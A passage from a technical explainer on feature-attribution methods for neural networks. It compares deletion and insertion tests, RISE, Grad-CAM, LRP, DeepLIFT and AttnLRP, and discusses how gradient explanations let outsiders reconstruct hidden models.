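Petsiuk and colleagues tested whether the top-ranked pixels drive the output. Their *deletion* test removes pixels from the highest-ranked down and plots the class's probability against the share removed. A good ranking makes the probability fall quickly, so a small area under the curve is better. The *insertion* test starts from a blurred image and restores the pixels in the same order, so a large area is better. An older approach checks whether the top-ranked pixel lies inside a box that a person drew around the object. This measures agreement with people, but a network may recognise a car by the road or a cow by the grass.

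In the original comparison on ResNet50, now mainly of historical interest, RISE had the best scores, with the lowest for deletion (0.108) and the highest for insertion (0.727). Grad-CAM scored 0.123 and 0.677, LIME 0.122 and 0.694, and occlusion 0.142 and 0.662. RISE used eight times as many masked images as LIME, so part of its lead over LIME may come from the extra images.

Both tests give the network images unlike those it was trained on. Sundararajan and colleagues had already objected in 2017 that the output may fall because the image has become strange, whether or not the missing pixels mattered. A strange image can also raise a probability. Petsiuk and colleagues warn that if the restored pixels form an oval on a plain background, the classifier may label the image a balloon. Starting from a blurred image reduces this problem for insertion. For deletion, they replaced pixels with a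 constant colour instead, because a good classifier can often infer what a small blurred patch contains from its surroundings.

### Masking and gradients in 2026

The most direct recent comparison of the two approaches, *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (Jia, Zhao and Li, 2026), had opposite results on two kinds of image. It compared Grad-CAM with RISE, which used 4,000 masks per image. The first dataset contains maps of defects on silicon wafers, and the second contains photographs of industrial products and materials, which the networks classify as good or defective. In both tests, a blank pixel has the value zero.

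| Images and network | Deletion, Grad-CAM | Deletion, RISE | Insertion, Grad-CAM | Insertion, RISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wafer maps, ResNet18 | 0.486 | 0.091 | 0.531 | 0.858 |
| Wafer maps, DenseNet121 | 0.544 | 0.130 | 0.501 | 0.823 |
| Product photographs, ResNet18 | 0.413 | 0.886 | 0.846 | 0.905 |
| Product photographs, DenseNet121 | 0.671 | 0.938 | 0.944 | 0.937 |

RISE does much better than Grad-CAM on the wafer maps. Zero is the normal background value there, so a masked wafer map is less strange than a masked photograph. Grad-CAM was also unusually weak. For the ResNet, it highlighted nearly the same patch in the upper-left corner of every wafer, and its scores had almost no correlation with the position of the defects. A ResNet normally shrinks each side of its input 32-fold, which would leave a final feature map of only four cells for these 64-pixel images. Jia and colleagues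 did not try an earlier layer or integrated gradients, so the result is stronger evidence against Grad-CAM at the last layer than against open-box methods in general.

On the photographs, Grad-CAM did better than RISE on both deletion tests, while the insertion tests were split. The likely reason is that blank patches look like defects. With DenseNet121 and RISE's ranking, the probability of "defective" averaged about 0.94 in both the deletion and insertion tests, so the choice of visible pixels can hardly have mattered. If the network classifies almost every masked photograph as defective, RISE has little variation to use in ranking pixels. Still, its heatmaps overlapped the human-marked defects slightly more than Grad-CAM's did. Finer masks did not solve RISE's problem on the deletion tests.

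The replacement value can also change how the methods rank. Jia and colleagues tested a transformer, a network that passes information between image patches through attention weights, and used those weights as the explanation. On the wafer maps, the attention weights had a deletion score of 0.221 when pixels were replaced with zeros, well ahead of Grad-CAM on the two convolutional networks. When the pixels were blurred instead, they scored 0.693, behind Grad-CAM on both networks.

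Masking has a clearer advantage on everyday photographs. In *A Good Initialization Is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution*, Gu, Wang and colleagues (2026) divided each image into 64 regions and tested rankings on ResNet-101, a deeper version of ResNet50. For images the network classified correctly, the plain gradient scored 0.466 for insertion and 0.375 for deletion, while RISE scored 0.622 and 0.248. On another convolutional network, trained to match pictures with captions, RISE scored 0.450 for insertion, compared with 0.343 for a version of integrated gradients and 0.339 for the plain gradient.

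A greedy search scored better than all of them on ResNet-101, with 0.841 for insertion and 0.130 for deletion. It starts with the whole image hidden, reveals whichever region raises the class's probability most, and repeats this until the whole image is visible. This takes about 4,080 network runs per image. Gu and colleagues improved the insertion score slightly, to 0.848, and reduced the number of runs to about 3,730 by first searching for a good set of eight regions. Their deletion score was slightly worse, at 0.142.

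These tests favour masking methods by design. Greedy search chooses each region to raise the probability as fast as possible, which is almost exactly what insertion measures, and RISE also uses partly hidden images. The gradient measures the effect of small changes to the complete image, so it can be correct and still score badly on these tests. Insertion is still a relevant test for someone who wants to know which parts of a photograph are enough for the network to recognise a dog, and the black-box methods are the better choice for that purpose.

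### Cutting part of the image off from the output

Rao and colleagues avoided using masked images by building networks in which some pixels cannot affect the output. Their setting, DiFull, places four images in a two-by-two grid. The network processes each image separately, and each has its own final classifier, with no connections from the other three. When a method explains the top-left classifier's output, any credit it gives to pixels in the other images must be wrong. The top-left and bottom-right images belong to the same class, to detect methods that highlight anything resembling the class whether or not the network used it.

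Rao and colleagues ran 2,000 tests of each method on VGG19 and ResNet152, two classifiers trained on everyday photographs. They measured the share of positive credit that fell on the correct image. A perfect method scores 1, and one that spreads its credit evenly scores 1/4.

Gradient methods were necessarily nearly perfect, because a disconnected pixel has a gradient of exactly zero. Occlusion also did well, because hiding a disconnected image does not change the score. Grad-CAM highlighted both images of the repeated class. The earlier example with one feature map shows why. Suppose the map has the value 4 in the top-left and bottom-right cells, but the score for "dog" is 3 times the top-left cell only. The slope is 3 for that cell and 0 for the other three, and Grad-CAM averages these to get a weight of 3/4 for the whole map. Its heatmap then shows 3 in both corners. Multiplying each cell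 by its own slope would have given 12 in the top-left corner and 0 in the bottom-right.

RISE did poorly. Rao and colleagues attribute this to its random masks, which give a disconnected pixel credit when it happens to be visible alongside pixels that matter. They used only 1,000 masks, and more would reduce this noise. The measure also seems unfair to RISE, because RISE gives a region with no effect the average output as its score, instead of zero. If that average were 0.5 and pixels in the connected image scored 0.6, the connected image would get only 29 per cent of the credit even with unlimited masks, although all its pixels would rank above the rest. Subtracting the average output from every score would fix this without changing the ranking.

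DiFull reveals false credit, but not whether a method ranks the connected pixels in the right order. Rao and colleagues also tested ordinary grids, where the network processes all four images together and each contains a different class. On these grids, gradient methods applied to the pixels gave almost as much positive credit to the wrong images as to the right one. Some of that credit may be correct, because two dogs of different breeds share features and the network can use them from both images. But much of it is noise. *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues, 2026) reports that scores from integrated gradients can also shift substantially after slight changes to the input or the model.

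Grad-CAM did much better on the ordinary grids, but it had an easier task because it explained only the part of the network after the last convolutional layer. When Rao and colleagues applied integrated gradients to the same layer, the two methods located the right image about equally well. Blurring the pixel-level heatmap from integrated gradients also removed Grad-CAM's advantage. On VGG19, with a wide enough blur, integrated gradients located the right image better than Grad-CAM, even though it explained the whole network. The same blur did not help gradient times input on networks with batch normalisation, which rescales the values between layers, so an engineer would have to check whether blurring helps on each new architecture.

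## Relevance passed back through the layers of a network

In the tests on grids of four images, gradient methods applied to the pixels gave the wrong images almost as much positive credit as the right one. Rao and colleagues ran the same tests on layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which located the right image well even when applied to the pixels. LRP treats the network's output as relevance and divides it among the neurons of the last layer, then among those of the layer before, and so on back to the pixels. The total stays the same at every step, so the pixels' scores add up to the output.

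Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, define LRP by this conservation requirement, not by a single formula. They point out that conservation alone permits poor explanations. For instance, dividing relevance in proportion to the absolute size of each contribution would give every pixel the same sign as the output, even pixels that counted against it. Users of LRP therefore have to choose a rule for each layer.

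### Three rules, worked on one layer

A neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the results, usually adds a constant called a bias, and applies an activation function such as ReLU. Let $z_{ij}$ be the contribution of input *i* to neuron *j*, which is the input's value times its weight. The basic rule divides each neuron's relevance in proportion to these contributions, and an input collects shares from all the neurons it feeds:

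$$R_i=\sum_j\frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_k z_{kj}}\,R_j$$

Relevance passes through the activation function unchanged, which *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) calls the identity rule.

Suppose three inputs feed two neurons, A and B, which have no biases. A has a relevance of 10, and the inputs contribute 6, 3 and −4 to it. B has a relevance of 4, and the inputs contribute 3, 1 and 0. The contributions to A add up to 5, so the inputs receive 10 × 6/5 = 12, 10 × 3/5 = 6 and 10 × (−4/5) = −8 from A. The contributions to B add up to 4, which equals its relevance, so the inputs receive 3, 1 and 0 from B. The inputs' scores are therefore 15, 7 and −8, which add up to 14, the combined relevance of A and B.

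The basic rule becomes unstable when contributions nearly cancel. If the last contribution to A were −8.99 instead of −4, the total would be only 0.01, and A would pass on 6,000, 3,000 and −8,990. The epsilon rule prevents this by moving the total away from zero by a small amount ε, though it loses some relevance. The z-plus rule avoids the problem by leaving out negative contributions. It is a special case of a rule by Bach and colleagues that lets the user choose how much weight to give positive and negative contributions.

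| Rule | *x*₁ | *x*₂ | *x*₃ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 15 | 7 | −8 | 14 |
| Epsilon, with ε = 0.25 | 14.25 | 6.66 | −7.62 | 13.29 |
| z-plus | 9.67 | 4.33 | 0 | 14 |

By absolute size, *x*₃ ranks second under the basic rule and last under z-plus. Negative scores can be informative. When Bach and colleagues explained the score a network gave "6" when shown a handwritten 2, the lower part of the digit had positive relevance and the upper arc, which a 6 lacks, had negative relevance. Using z-plus at every layer would have given all the pixels the same sign.

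Sarpong and Commey note that the epsilon rule is equivalent to gradient times input in a ReLU network without biases, though strictly this holds only when ε is negligible. Each active neuron's relevance equals its value times the slope of the output with respect to it. The rule divides this relevance by the neuron's total input, which equals its value, so only the slope remains. Because the rule reduces to gradient times input on such a network, its scores cannot depend on how the network is implemented. Scores can depend on the implementation with z-plus, with some ways of handling biases, and with layers that multiply their inputs together.

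### DeepLIFT and the reference input

DeepLIFT also works backwards through the layers, but it distributes the difference between the network's output and its output for a reference input, whereas LRP distributes the output itself. It runs the network on the actual input and the reference input and records how much each neuron's value changes. Its Rescale rule divides the change in an activation function's output by the change in its input, and uses the result, called a multiplier, in place of the function's slope. DeepLIFT multiplies the multipliers along each path through the network and adds the products across paths.

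This solves the saturation problem in the earlier model, 1 − ReLU(1 − *x*₁ − *x*₂), at the input (0.5, 1.5). With (0, 0) as the reference, the value entering the ReLU falls from 1 to −1 and the value leaving it falls from 1 to 0, so the multiplier is 1/2. The two minus signs in the formula cancel, so the scores are 0.5 × 1/2 = 0.25 and 1.5 × 1/2 = 0.75, the same as with integrated gradients. A second DeepLIFT rule, RevealCancel, is for cases where positive and negative effects offset each other.

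If the reference is all zeros and a ReLU network has no biases, DeepLIFT with the Rescale rule also reduces to gradient times input. Biases break this agreement, and they are what Sundararajan and colleagues used to show that neither DeepLIFT nor LRP is implementation-invariant. Their two networks are

$$f=\text{ReLU}\bigl(\text{ReLU}(x_1)-1-\text{ReLU}(x_2)\bigr),\qquad g=\text{ReLU}\bigl(\text{ReLU}(x_1-1)-\text{ReLU}(x_2)\bigr)$$

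The networks *f* and *g* always give the same output, because the values inside their outer ReLUs differ only when *x*₁ is below 1, and both outputs are then 0. At the input (3, 1), both output 1. Measured from (0, 0), the Rescale scores are 1.5 and −0.5 for *f* but 2 and −1 for *g*. The scores differ because the value entering the outer ReLU rises from −1 to 1 in *f* but only from 0 to 1 in *g*, while the output rises from 0 to 1 in both. The multiplier is therefore 1/2 for *f* and 1 for *g*. Integrated gradients give 1.5 and −0.5 for both networks.

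The LRP scores depend on how the rule treats the bias. If the basic rule divides all the relevance among the inputs, its scores are the same as DeepLIFT's and differ between the networks. If the bias receives a share, as in Bach and colleagues' formula, the scores for both networks are 3 and −1, the gradient times the input. One program's "LRP" could therefore give these networks the same explanation while another's gives them different ones.

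### Multiplying three numbers

The rules so far divide sums. Some networks also multiply one computed value by another, and the usual rule then gives half of the relevance to each factor. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* shows what can go wrong with the product of 2, 3 and 4. A computer multiplies two numbers at a time, so it has to group them:

| Order of multiplication | Relevance of 2 | Relevance of 3 | Relevance of 4 |
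|---|---|---|---|
| (2 × 3) × 4 | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| 2 × (3 × 4) | 12 | 6 | 6 |

In the first row, the output of 24 splits into 12 for the number 4 and 12 for the product of 2 and 3, which then splits into 6 each. A number that goes through two multiplications gets a quarter of the output, and one that goes through a single multiplication gets half. The top-ranked input therefore depends on where the programmer put the brackets.

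A leave-one-out test, which removes one input and measures the change in output, scores the three numbers equally, because setting any of them to zero changes the output by 24, whichever grouping the program uses. Integrated gradients and Shapley values, both measured from a baseline of zeros, give 8 to each number. LRP would too if it treated the whole product as one step and split the relevance equally among the three numbers.

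### An extra layer that redirects relevance

Rao and colleagues produced a more extreme failure in the image classifier VGG19. They used DiFull, where each classifier is connected to only one of the four images in a grid. Between the final feature maps and one of these classifiers, they inserted a linear layer. Most of its neurons pass on the original signal. Of two extra neurons, one outputs the sum of the activations from the three disconnected images, and the other outputs the negative of that sum. Both feed the next layer with equal weights, so their contributions cancel and don't change the classifier's output for any grid.

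The z-plus rule ignores the negative contributions that cancel the positive ones. Suppose a neuron in the classifier receives 5 from its own image and also receives 95 and −95 from the extra neurons. Its total is still 5, but z-plus gives 95 per cent of its relevance to the positive extra neuron, which passes it on to the disconnected images. In Rao and colleagues' example, nearly all the relevance moved to images that could not have affected the output.

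The basic rule would still work after this change. It would give the two extra neurons 19 and −19 times the original neuron's relevance, and these amounts would cancel again when they reached the disconnected images. The z-plus rule fails because it discards negative contributions, which is also why its heatmaps are clean.

### Rules for transformers

Transformers, the networks behind current language models, multiply computed values at every layer. They split a text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. In an attention step, the network compares a token's *query* with the *keys* of other tokens to get a score for each. A function called softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and the output is the average of the tokens' *values* with these weights. In matrix form, with *d* as the length of a key,

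$$Z=\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d}},\qquad A=\text{softmax}(Z),\qquad O=AV$$

LRP's rules for sums do not cover the two products or the softmax. An early adaptation, *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019), used relevance to score attention heads, which run attention steps in parallel. It passed relevance back only as far as the layer containing the heads, not to the input tokens. Some later versions left out the blocks between attention steps, according to *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*.

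*XAI for Transformers* (2022) identified attention heads and LayerNorm, a step that rescales each token's representation, as the main reasons gradient explanations of transformers are unreliable. Its method, CP-LRP, treats the attention weights as constants and sends all relevance to the values. Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues objected in *AttnLRP* (2024) that this ignores how the network computed those weights. Their method gives half the relevance to the weights and passes that half back through the softmax to the queries and keys.

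A small example shows the difference. Suppose two tokens have values of 4 and 8 and attention weights of 0.75 and 0.25, so the output is 3 + 2 = 5. CP-LRP gives the values relevances of 3 and 2. AttnLRP gives them 1.5 and 1, and gives the weights the same amounts. It then moves relevance from the weights to the attention scores by a linear approximation of the softmax:

$$R_{Z_i}=Z_i\Bigl(R_{A_i}-A_i\sum_k R_{A_k}\Bigr)$$

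Attention scores of 1.10 and 0 would produce these weights. The score of 1.10 receives 1.10 × (1.5 − 0.75 × 2.5) = −0.41, and the other receives 0. The negative sign makes sense because more attention to the token with the value 4 means less attention to the one with the value 8. CP-LRP cannot show this effect. The weights had a total relevance of 2.5, but the scores have a total of only −0.41. The constant term of the linear approximation absorbs the difference, much as a bias can in an ordinary layer.

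Achtibat and colleagues report that AttnLRP was more faithful than existing methods on LLaMa 2, Mixtral 8x7b, Flan-T5 and vision transformers, and that it takes about as much computation as a single backward pass. An engineer can implement such rules by changing how the software computes gradients at certain layers, then multiplying the result by the input. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) does this for forecasting models and averages the absolute scores over many inputs to get a global ranking.

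The same pass gives every neuron inside the model a relevance score. The uses suggested for these scores in LXT, the software library for AttnLRP, are labeling neurons and steering the text a model generates. Relevance patching uses LRP's rules to rank a model's internal components.

The rules are still changing. *Revisiting LRP* argues that earlier versions of LRP for transformers ignored the encoding of each token's position, which violates conservation and loses the relevance of position. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) passes relevance through each operation in the computation graph that the software builds when it runs the model. This should make LRP easier to apply to new architectures, but it makes the scores depend on the implementation. Under equal splitting, regrouping the factors of a product would change the graph and therefore the scores.

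### Leave-one-out tests on transformers

*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (by You, Zeng and colleagues) tested whether the problem with products also arises in a trained network. The team trained two small attention networks without softmax to recognise handwritten digits. The networks shared the same weights but multiplied the queries, keys and values in a different order. Their outputs were the same, but their AttnLRP scores had a correlation of 0.79. Integrated gradients, which are implementation invariant, agreed perfectly between the networks but had a correlation of −0.37 with leave-one-out scores. The products in an ordinary transformer cannot be reordered this way because there is a softmax between them.

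The team then compared explanations of BERT, an older language model, on two sets of film reviews, the short texts of SST and the long ones of IMDB. They computed leave-one-out scores by masking one token at a time and measuring the change in the model's output. They also ran a deletion test twice, once removing the lowest-ranked tokens first and once the highest-ranked. A larger gap between the two results indicates a better explanation.

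| Method | Correlation with leave-one-out, SST | Correlation with leave-one-out, IMDB | Gap, SST | Gap, IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.83 | 6.36 |
| CP-LRP | 0.52 | 0.26 | 0.79 | 6.75 |
| Integrated gradients | −0.05 | 0.00 | 0.12 | −0.72 |
| Leave-one-out | 1 | 1 | 0.78 | 3.14 |

You et al. attribute the differences between AttnLRP and leave-one-out to AttnLRP's rules for products and softmax. They give two reasons why the softmax rule may fail. First, when all the attention scores are equal, softmax produces equal weights by default, and LRP may count this default as evidence from the tokens. Second, when the scores are large but similar, the slope at the current input is a poor guide to the effect of removing a token entirely.

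CP-LRP's higher correlation on SST supports this account but does not show how much each of the two causes contributes, because CP-LRP drops both the softmax rule and the equal split between weights and values. The team also switched from AttnLRP to CP-LRP in only some of BERT's 12 layers. On SST, switching the last six raised the correlation from 0.22 to 0.55, slightly higher than when all 12 were switched. On IMDB the changes were small, and switching only the last two layers lowered the correlation from 0.25 to 0.20. The conclusion that the softmax rule does the most harm in the middle and later layers therefore rests mainly on the short reviews in SST.

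Leave-one-out is also a doubtful standard for long texts. On IMDB, its own ranking had a gap of 3.14, about half that of either LRP method. A long review may express the same opinion many times, so removing one word changes little even if the model relies on such words together. The IMDB removal test also took out 16 tokens at a time, which somewhat disadvantages single-token scores. A low correlation with leave-one-out on these reviews is therefore not good evidence that LRP is unfaithful. You et al. acknowledge that masking may give the model unusual inputs and that they tested only BERT and a simple attention network.

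### How much the counterexamples matter in practice

LRP's main practical advantage is that it reduces the noise in pixel-level gradients with about as much computation as one backward pass. Ordinary networks are also not built to exploit its weaknesses, since training rewards correct outputs and doesn't favor layers that misdirect relevance. LRP gave almost no credit to the disconnected images in DiFull before Rao and colleagues added their extra layer.

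However, the noise reduction depends heavily on the rule. Rao and colleagues also tested the gamma rule, which gives extra weight to positive contributions. It matches the epsilon rule at γ = 0 and approaches z-plus as γ grows. LRP located the right image well with γ at 0.1 or above but poorly with γ at 0.01 or below, especially when relevance was passed all the way back to the pixels. They attribute this to the fact that favouring positive contributions preserves the signs of the scores from the last layers, where most methods already locate objects well. Their measure also counts only positive credit, which suits z-plus. So LRP's heatmaps are clean partly because they leave out evidence against the class, and they may show little about what the earlier layers do with that evidence.

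The defence is also weaker when the supplier of a model has an interest in how it is explained. A lender could add a cancelling layer to hide its use of some feature, and comparing the model's decisions before and after would not reveal the change. An auditor with the weights could find the layer or use the gradient, which the change does not affect, but an auditor who received only the LRP scores could do neither.

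Engineers can also change the scores without meaning to, by merging layers or reordering a product to make a program faster. Rao and colleagues merged batch normalisation into neighbouring layers before applying LRP. You and colleagues suggest, but have not yet developed, a similar standard form for transformers that would treat a larger part of the attention step as a single block. In the meantime, an engineer can rewrite a network without changing its outputs and check whether LRP still ranks the same features at the top.

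## How much gradients reveal about a hidden network

A gradient used to rank an image's pixels also reveals information about the network, and enough gradients can determine the network completely. One can compare how much different explanations disclose by counting the inputs an outsider must submit to learn the model, or to answer some question about it, with and without each explanation.

An outsider who sees only total scores from the invented credit scorecard needs 17 applications to compare every band of its four features. If every response also listed the points lost on each feature, five applications would be enough, because each could test a new band of all four features at once.

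### Finding the hidden units

Milli, Schmidt and colleagues (2018), in *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations*, worked out the count for a small neural network. It has *d* inputs and one hidden layer of *h* ReLU units:

$$f(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{h}w_i\,\text{ReLU}(A_i\cdot x)$$

Here $A_i$ is the list of input weights of hidden unit *i*, and $w_i$ is its output weight. The observer knows the network has this form but does not know the weights. The observer chooses the inputs and receives either the output alone or the output with its gradient.

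Milli and colleagues assume that every $A_i$ has length 1 and that no two units have parallel weights. These two assumptions don't exclude any functions, because anyone can rescale or merge units without changing the function. Their further assumption that the $A_i$ are linearly independent is restrictive, because it rules out networks with more hidden units than inputs.

Each hidden unit is active on one side of a boundary and inactive on the other. The gradient is the sum of $w_iA_i$ over the active units, so it stays constant between boundaries and changes by exactly $w_iA_i$ or $-w_iA_i$ at the boundary of unit *i*. Take this network with two inputs and two hidden units (without rescaling its weights to length 1):

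$$f(x_1,x_2)=2\,\text{ReLU}(x_1)-\text{ReLU}(3x_1+4x_2)$$

Hold *x*₂ at 1 and let *x*₁ run from −3 to 5:

| *x*₁ | Active units | Gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Below −4/3 | None | (0, 0) |
| −4/3 to 0 | Second | (−3, −4) |
| Above 0 | Both | (−1, −4) |

The gradients at the two ends differ, so there must be a boundary between them, and a binary search can find it. The gradient at the midpoint, 1, differs from the gradient at the left end, so the search moves to the left half. The gradient at the next midpoint, −1, also differs from the one at the left end, so the search continues between −3 and −1. Each query halves the interval, which closes in on −4/3. The gradient changes there by (−3, −4), which gives the second unit's weights. A second search, starting just to the right of −4/3, finds a change of (2, 0) at 0, which gives the first unit's weights.

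A change in the gradient does not show which side of the boundary the unit is active on. The gradient would also change by (−3, −4) if a unit with slope (3, 4) switched off there. In this example, the zero gradient at the far left rules that out. In general, Milli and colleagues find the missing signs by comparing the network's outputs at 2*h* further points and solving linear equations.

The resulting network gives the same output as the original for every input, but it may differ internally. For instance, hidden units that cancel each other do not affect any gradient.

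### The two bounds

With gradients, the algorithm succeeds with probability 1 − δ after a number of queries on the order of

$$h\log\frac{h}{\delta}$$

The logarithm comes from the binary search, which must be finer when there are more hidden units, because the boundaries lie closer together, and when the allowed chance of failure is smaller. The number of queries cannot be reduced much further. The network has *dh* + *h* weights and each query returns *d* + 1 numbers, so any method needs at least *h* queries.

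With outputs alone, the same algorithm needs on the order of

$$d\,h\log\frac{h}{\delta}$$

The extra factor of *d* arises because someone who sees only the network's outputs has to estimate a gradient one coordinate at a time (for an image, one pixel at a time), which takes *d* + 1 runs. The network is linear between boundaries, so the estimate is exact unless one of the small changes to the input crosses a boundary.

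For example, a network with 50 hidden units that takes 784-pixel images has 39,250 weights. If each search takes 30 halvings, the observer needs about 1,500 gradients. Replacing each gradient with 785 outputs would take about 1.18 million outputs in total.

Part of this gap is avoidable. In *An Exact Poly-Time Membership-Queries Algorithm for Extracting a Three-Layer ReLU Network*, Daniely and Granot (2021) search along a line using only the slope along that line, which takes two outputs, and the observer needs the full gradient only at the end, once on each side of the boundary. Their method takes on the order of *h* log(1/δ) + *dh* queries, where δ now measures how far the network is from awkward cases such as two boundaries that almost coincide. In the example, that is about 81,500 outputs, or 54 times the number of gradients instead of 785 times. They also drop the requirement of linear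 independence and extend the method to many networks with a second hidden layer.

Gradients therefore save queries here but add no information that exact outputs lack, since they depend only on the function. Some networks are hard to extract with either kind of query. *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (2019) describes small ReLU networks whose output is zero except in one tiny region. If each input can take *p* distinguishable values, a network of width 3*k* can require on the order of $p^k$ output queries. Gradients would hardly help, because they are also zero outside that region.

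An observer who receives only the predicted label has an even harder task. *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (2025) found that some hidden units are almost always active, and the number of queries needed to see them switch can grow exponentially with the network's depth. Even so, *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (2026) reports rebuilding networks with four and six hidden layers of 16 units from labels alone. Its method recovered every unit except those that never or almost never switch on, and the copies agreed with the originals on more than 98 per cent of 100,000 random inputs.

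### Copying larger networks

The exact algorithm works only for networks with one hidden layer, so Milli and colleagues used a simpler method for larger networks. They trained a copy to match either the original's outputs alone or both its outputs and gradients, then measured the copy's accuracy on 10,000 test images. The images were handwritten digits (MNIST) or small colour photographs (CIFAR-10).

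| Network | Queries with gradients | Queries with outputs alone |
|---|---|---|
| One layer, digits | 1 | 784 |
| Convolutional, digits | 10 | 1,000 |
| Convolutional, photographs | 100 | 10,000 |

For two deeper classifiers, VGG11 and ResNet-18, gradients reduced the number of queries needed for 75 per cent accuracy about tenfold. They also helped when the observer had no suitable images and had to send random noise. On the convolutional digit network, ten queries with gradients produced a copy with 84 per cent accuracy, while 10,000 outputs produced one with only 71 per cent. The advantage could disappear if the observer did not know the type of network, as gradients helped very little in training a ResNet-18 to copy a VGG11.

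These savings are measured in queries, and a gradient contains much more data than an output. Ten gradients for a 784-pixel image contain at least 7,840 numbers, while 1,000 outputs with a probability for each of ten digits contain 10,000. An owner who limits or charges for queries should therefore count a gradient as far more than one output.

### The cost to the owner

Milli and colleagues conclude that a company offering gradient explanations for any input would effectively reveal its model. Legal protection for trade secrets would not stop an outsider from learning the model this way. Many lenders use logistic regression, and a lender that sent one applicant the exact probability and gradient from such a model would disclose every weight in it. For example, if the probability is 0.8 and the gradient is (0.32, −0.16), dividing the gradient by 0.8 × 0.2 gives the weights, 2 and −1.

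In *SoK*, a review of 25 attacks that use explanations, Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2026) argue that the usual labels obscure this risk. A service that keeps its weights secret but returns gradients discloses more than "black-box" suggests, while "white-box" wrongly implies access to the weights. They also warn that copying a model can still take many queries. MEGEX, an attack that generates its own images, needed 2.5 million queries with gradients to reach 81 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 20 million for a method that used outputs alone.

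Publishing a processed version of the gradient may not hide the network any better. In experiments by Milli and colleagues, SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients of several noisy copies of an image, was practically as useful to the observer as the raw gradient. Oksuz and colleagues report that SmoothGrad and integrated gradients helped MEGEX on two sets of images but were less effective on CIFAR-10.

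A ranking without the underlying slopes seems to disclose much less. *CUTPURSE* (Magara, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined an attack that copies models of tabular data by altering the features an explanation ranks highest and querying the model with the altered inputs. Across 30 combinations of dataset and model, using the SHAP ranking instead of a random choice of features lowered the agreement between copy and original by an average of 0.16 percentage points, which is indistinguishable from no effect. LIME also returns the edges of the ranges into which it divides each feature, and those edges raised agreement by up to 41 points. By default, however, they are quartiles of the background data, so an attacker with a small sample of similar data can usually calculate good substitutes. The study tested the ranking only as a guide to which features to alter, and its result does not cover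 explanations that return gradients.

Counterfactual explanations, which give the nearest input that would receive a different decision, can reveal as much as gradients. For a classifier that applies a threshold to a weighted sum, the smallest change that flips the decision is parallel to the weights. Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri (2022) use this in *XAudit* to check whether such a classifier depends on a particular feature. One query is enough, because the feature matters exactly when the counterfactual changes it. With decisions alone, the number of queries needed to learn the weights grows with the number of features. An anchor explanation, which gives a region where the decision stays the same, may in the worst case reveal nothing beyond the decision itself. In *From Counterfactuals to Trees*, Khouna, Ferry and Vidal (2025) develop algorithms that use counterfactuals to reconstruct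 exactly the function computed by a model built from decision trees.

### What one score says about nearby inputs

Most people who receive an explanation get only one, for a single input. They may see a positive SHAP score for income and conclude that a higher income would raise the output. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that for many kinds of model this conclusion can be no more reliable than a guess.

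The theorems cover scores that are complete and linear. Linearity here means that if a model is a sum of terms with one feature each, a feature's score depends only on its own term. Integrated gradients and the interventional version of SHAP have both properties. There are two main assumptions:

- The feature can vary continuously around the input, and part of the baseline or population lies outside the neighbourhood that the user is asking about.
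- The class of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour under test inside the neighbourhood with straight-line pieces outside it. ReLU networks of moderate size satisfy this, but linear models do not.

Suppose a user wants a rule that tells two behaviours apart from the score, such as "the output rises with this feature" and "the output falls". Its specificity is the chance that it correctly recognises the first behaviour, and its sensitivity is the chance that it correctly recognises the second, each taken for the least favourable model. The main theorem is

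$$\text{specificity}+\text{sensitivity}\le 1$$

A coin toss achieves 1/2 + 1/2 = 1, so no rule can do better than tossing a coin.

The proof works by changing the model outside the neighbourhood to give the score any desired value. Four models illustrate this, each with one feature, an input of 1 and a baseline of 0. Any method that satisfies completeness must give each model a score of *f*(1) − *f*(0).

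| Model | Output from 0 to 0.8 | Output above 0.8 | Score | Effect of a small increase at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | *x* | *x* | 1 | Output rises |
| B | 1.5*x* | 2 − *x* | 1 | Output falls |
| C | 1.25*x* | 1 | 1 | None |
| D | 1 − 0.25*x* | *x* | 0 | Output rises |

Model B's curve rises to 1.2 and then falls through 1, so B has the same score as A although it slopes the other way near the input. Models A and D are identical near the input but have different scores. With more features, we can add up a separate curve for each, and linearity keeps their scores separate.

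The gradient at 1 describes all four models correctly, and Bilodeau and colleagues prove that a gradient can always do this within a small enough neighbourhood. It fails for larger changes. In model B, the slope at 1 suggests that lowering the feature would raise the output, but lowering it to 0.5 reduces the output to 0.75.

Constraining the model can remove some of the ambiguity. If the model is monotonic, meaning its output can never fall as the feature rises, B and D are impossible. A lender with such a model therefore knows the direction of each effect without any scores. But A and C remain possible, so an applicant still can't tell from a score of 1 whether a small improvement would change anything.

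### Does this happen with trained networks?

The theorem concerns worst-case models, which training might not produce. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten networks on each of five tabular datasets and three image datasets. For 20 inputs per dataset, they moved one feature at a time by up to 10 per cent of its range in each direction. They checked whether the scores could be used to predict which direction raised the output and whether the output was unusually sensitive to the feature.

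SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every case. The plain gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the tabular tasks, but were also close to guessing on images. The image tests treated each pixel as a feature, so they provide little evidence about whether a heatmap can locate an object.

These results are a reason against using SHAP scores as advice, but they do not make the scores wrong. SHAP divides a model's output among the input features, which is a different task from predicting the effect of a small change.

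### Asking the model directly

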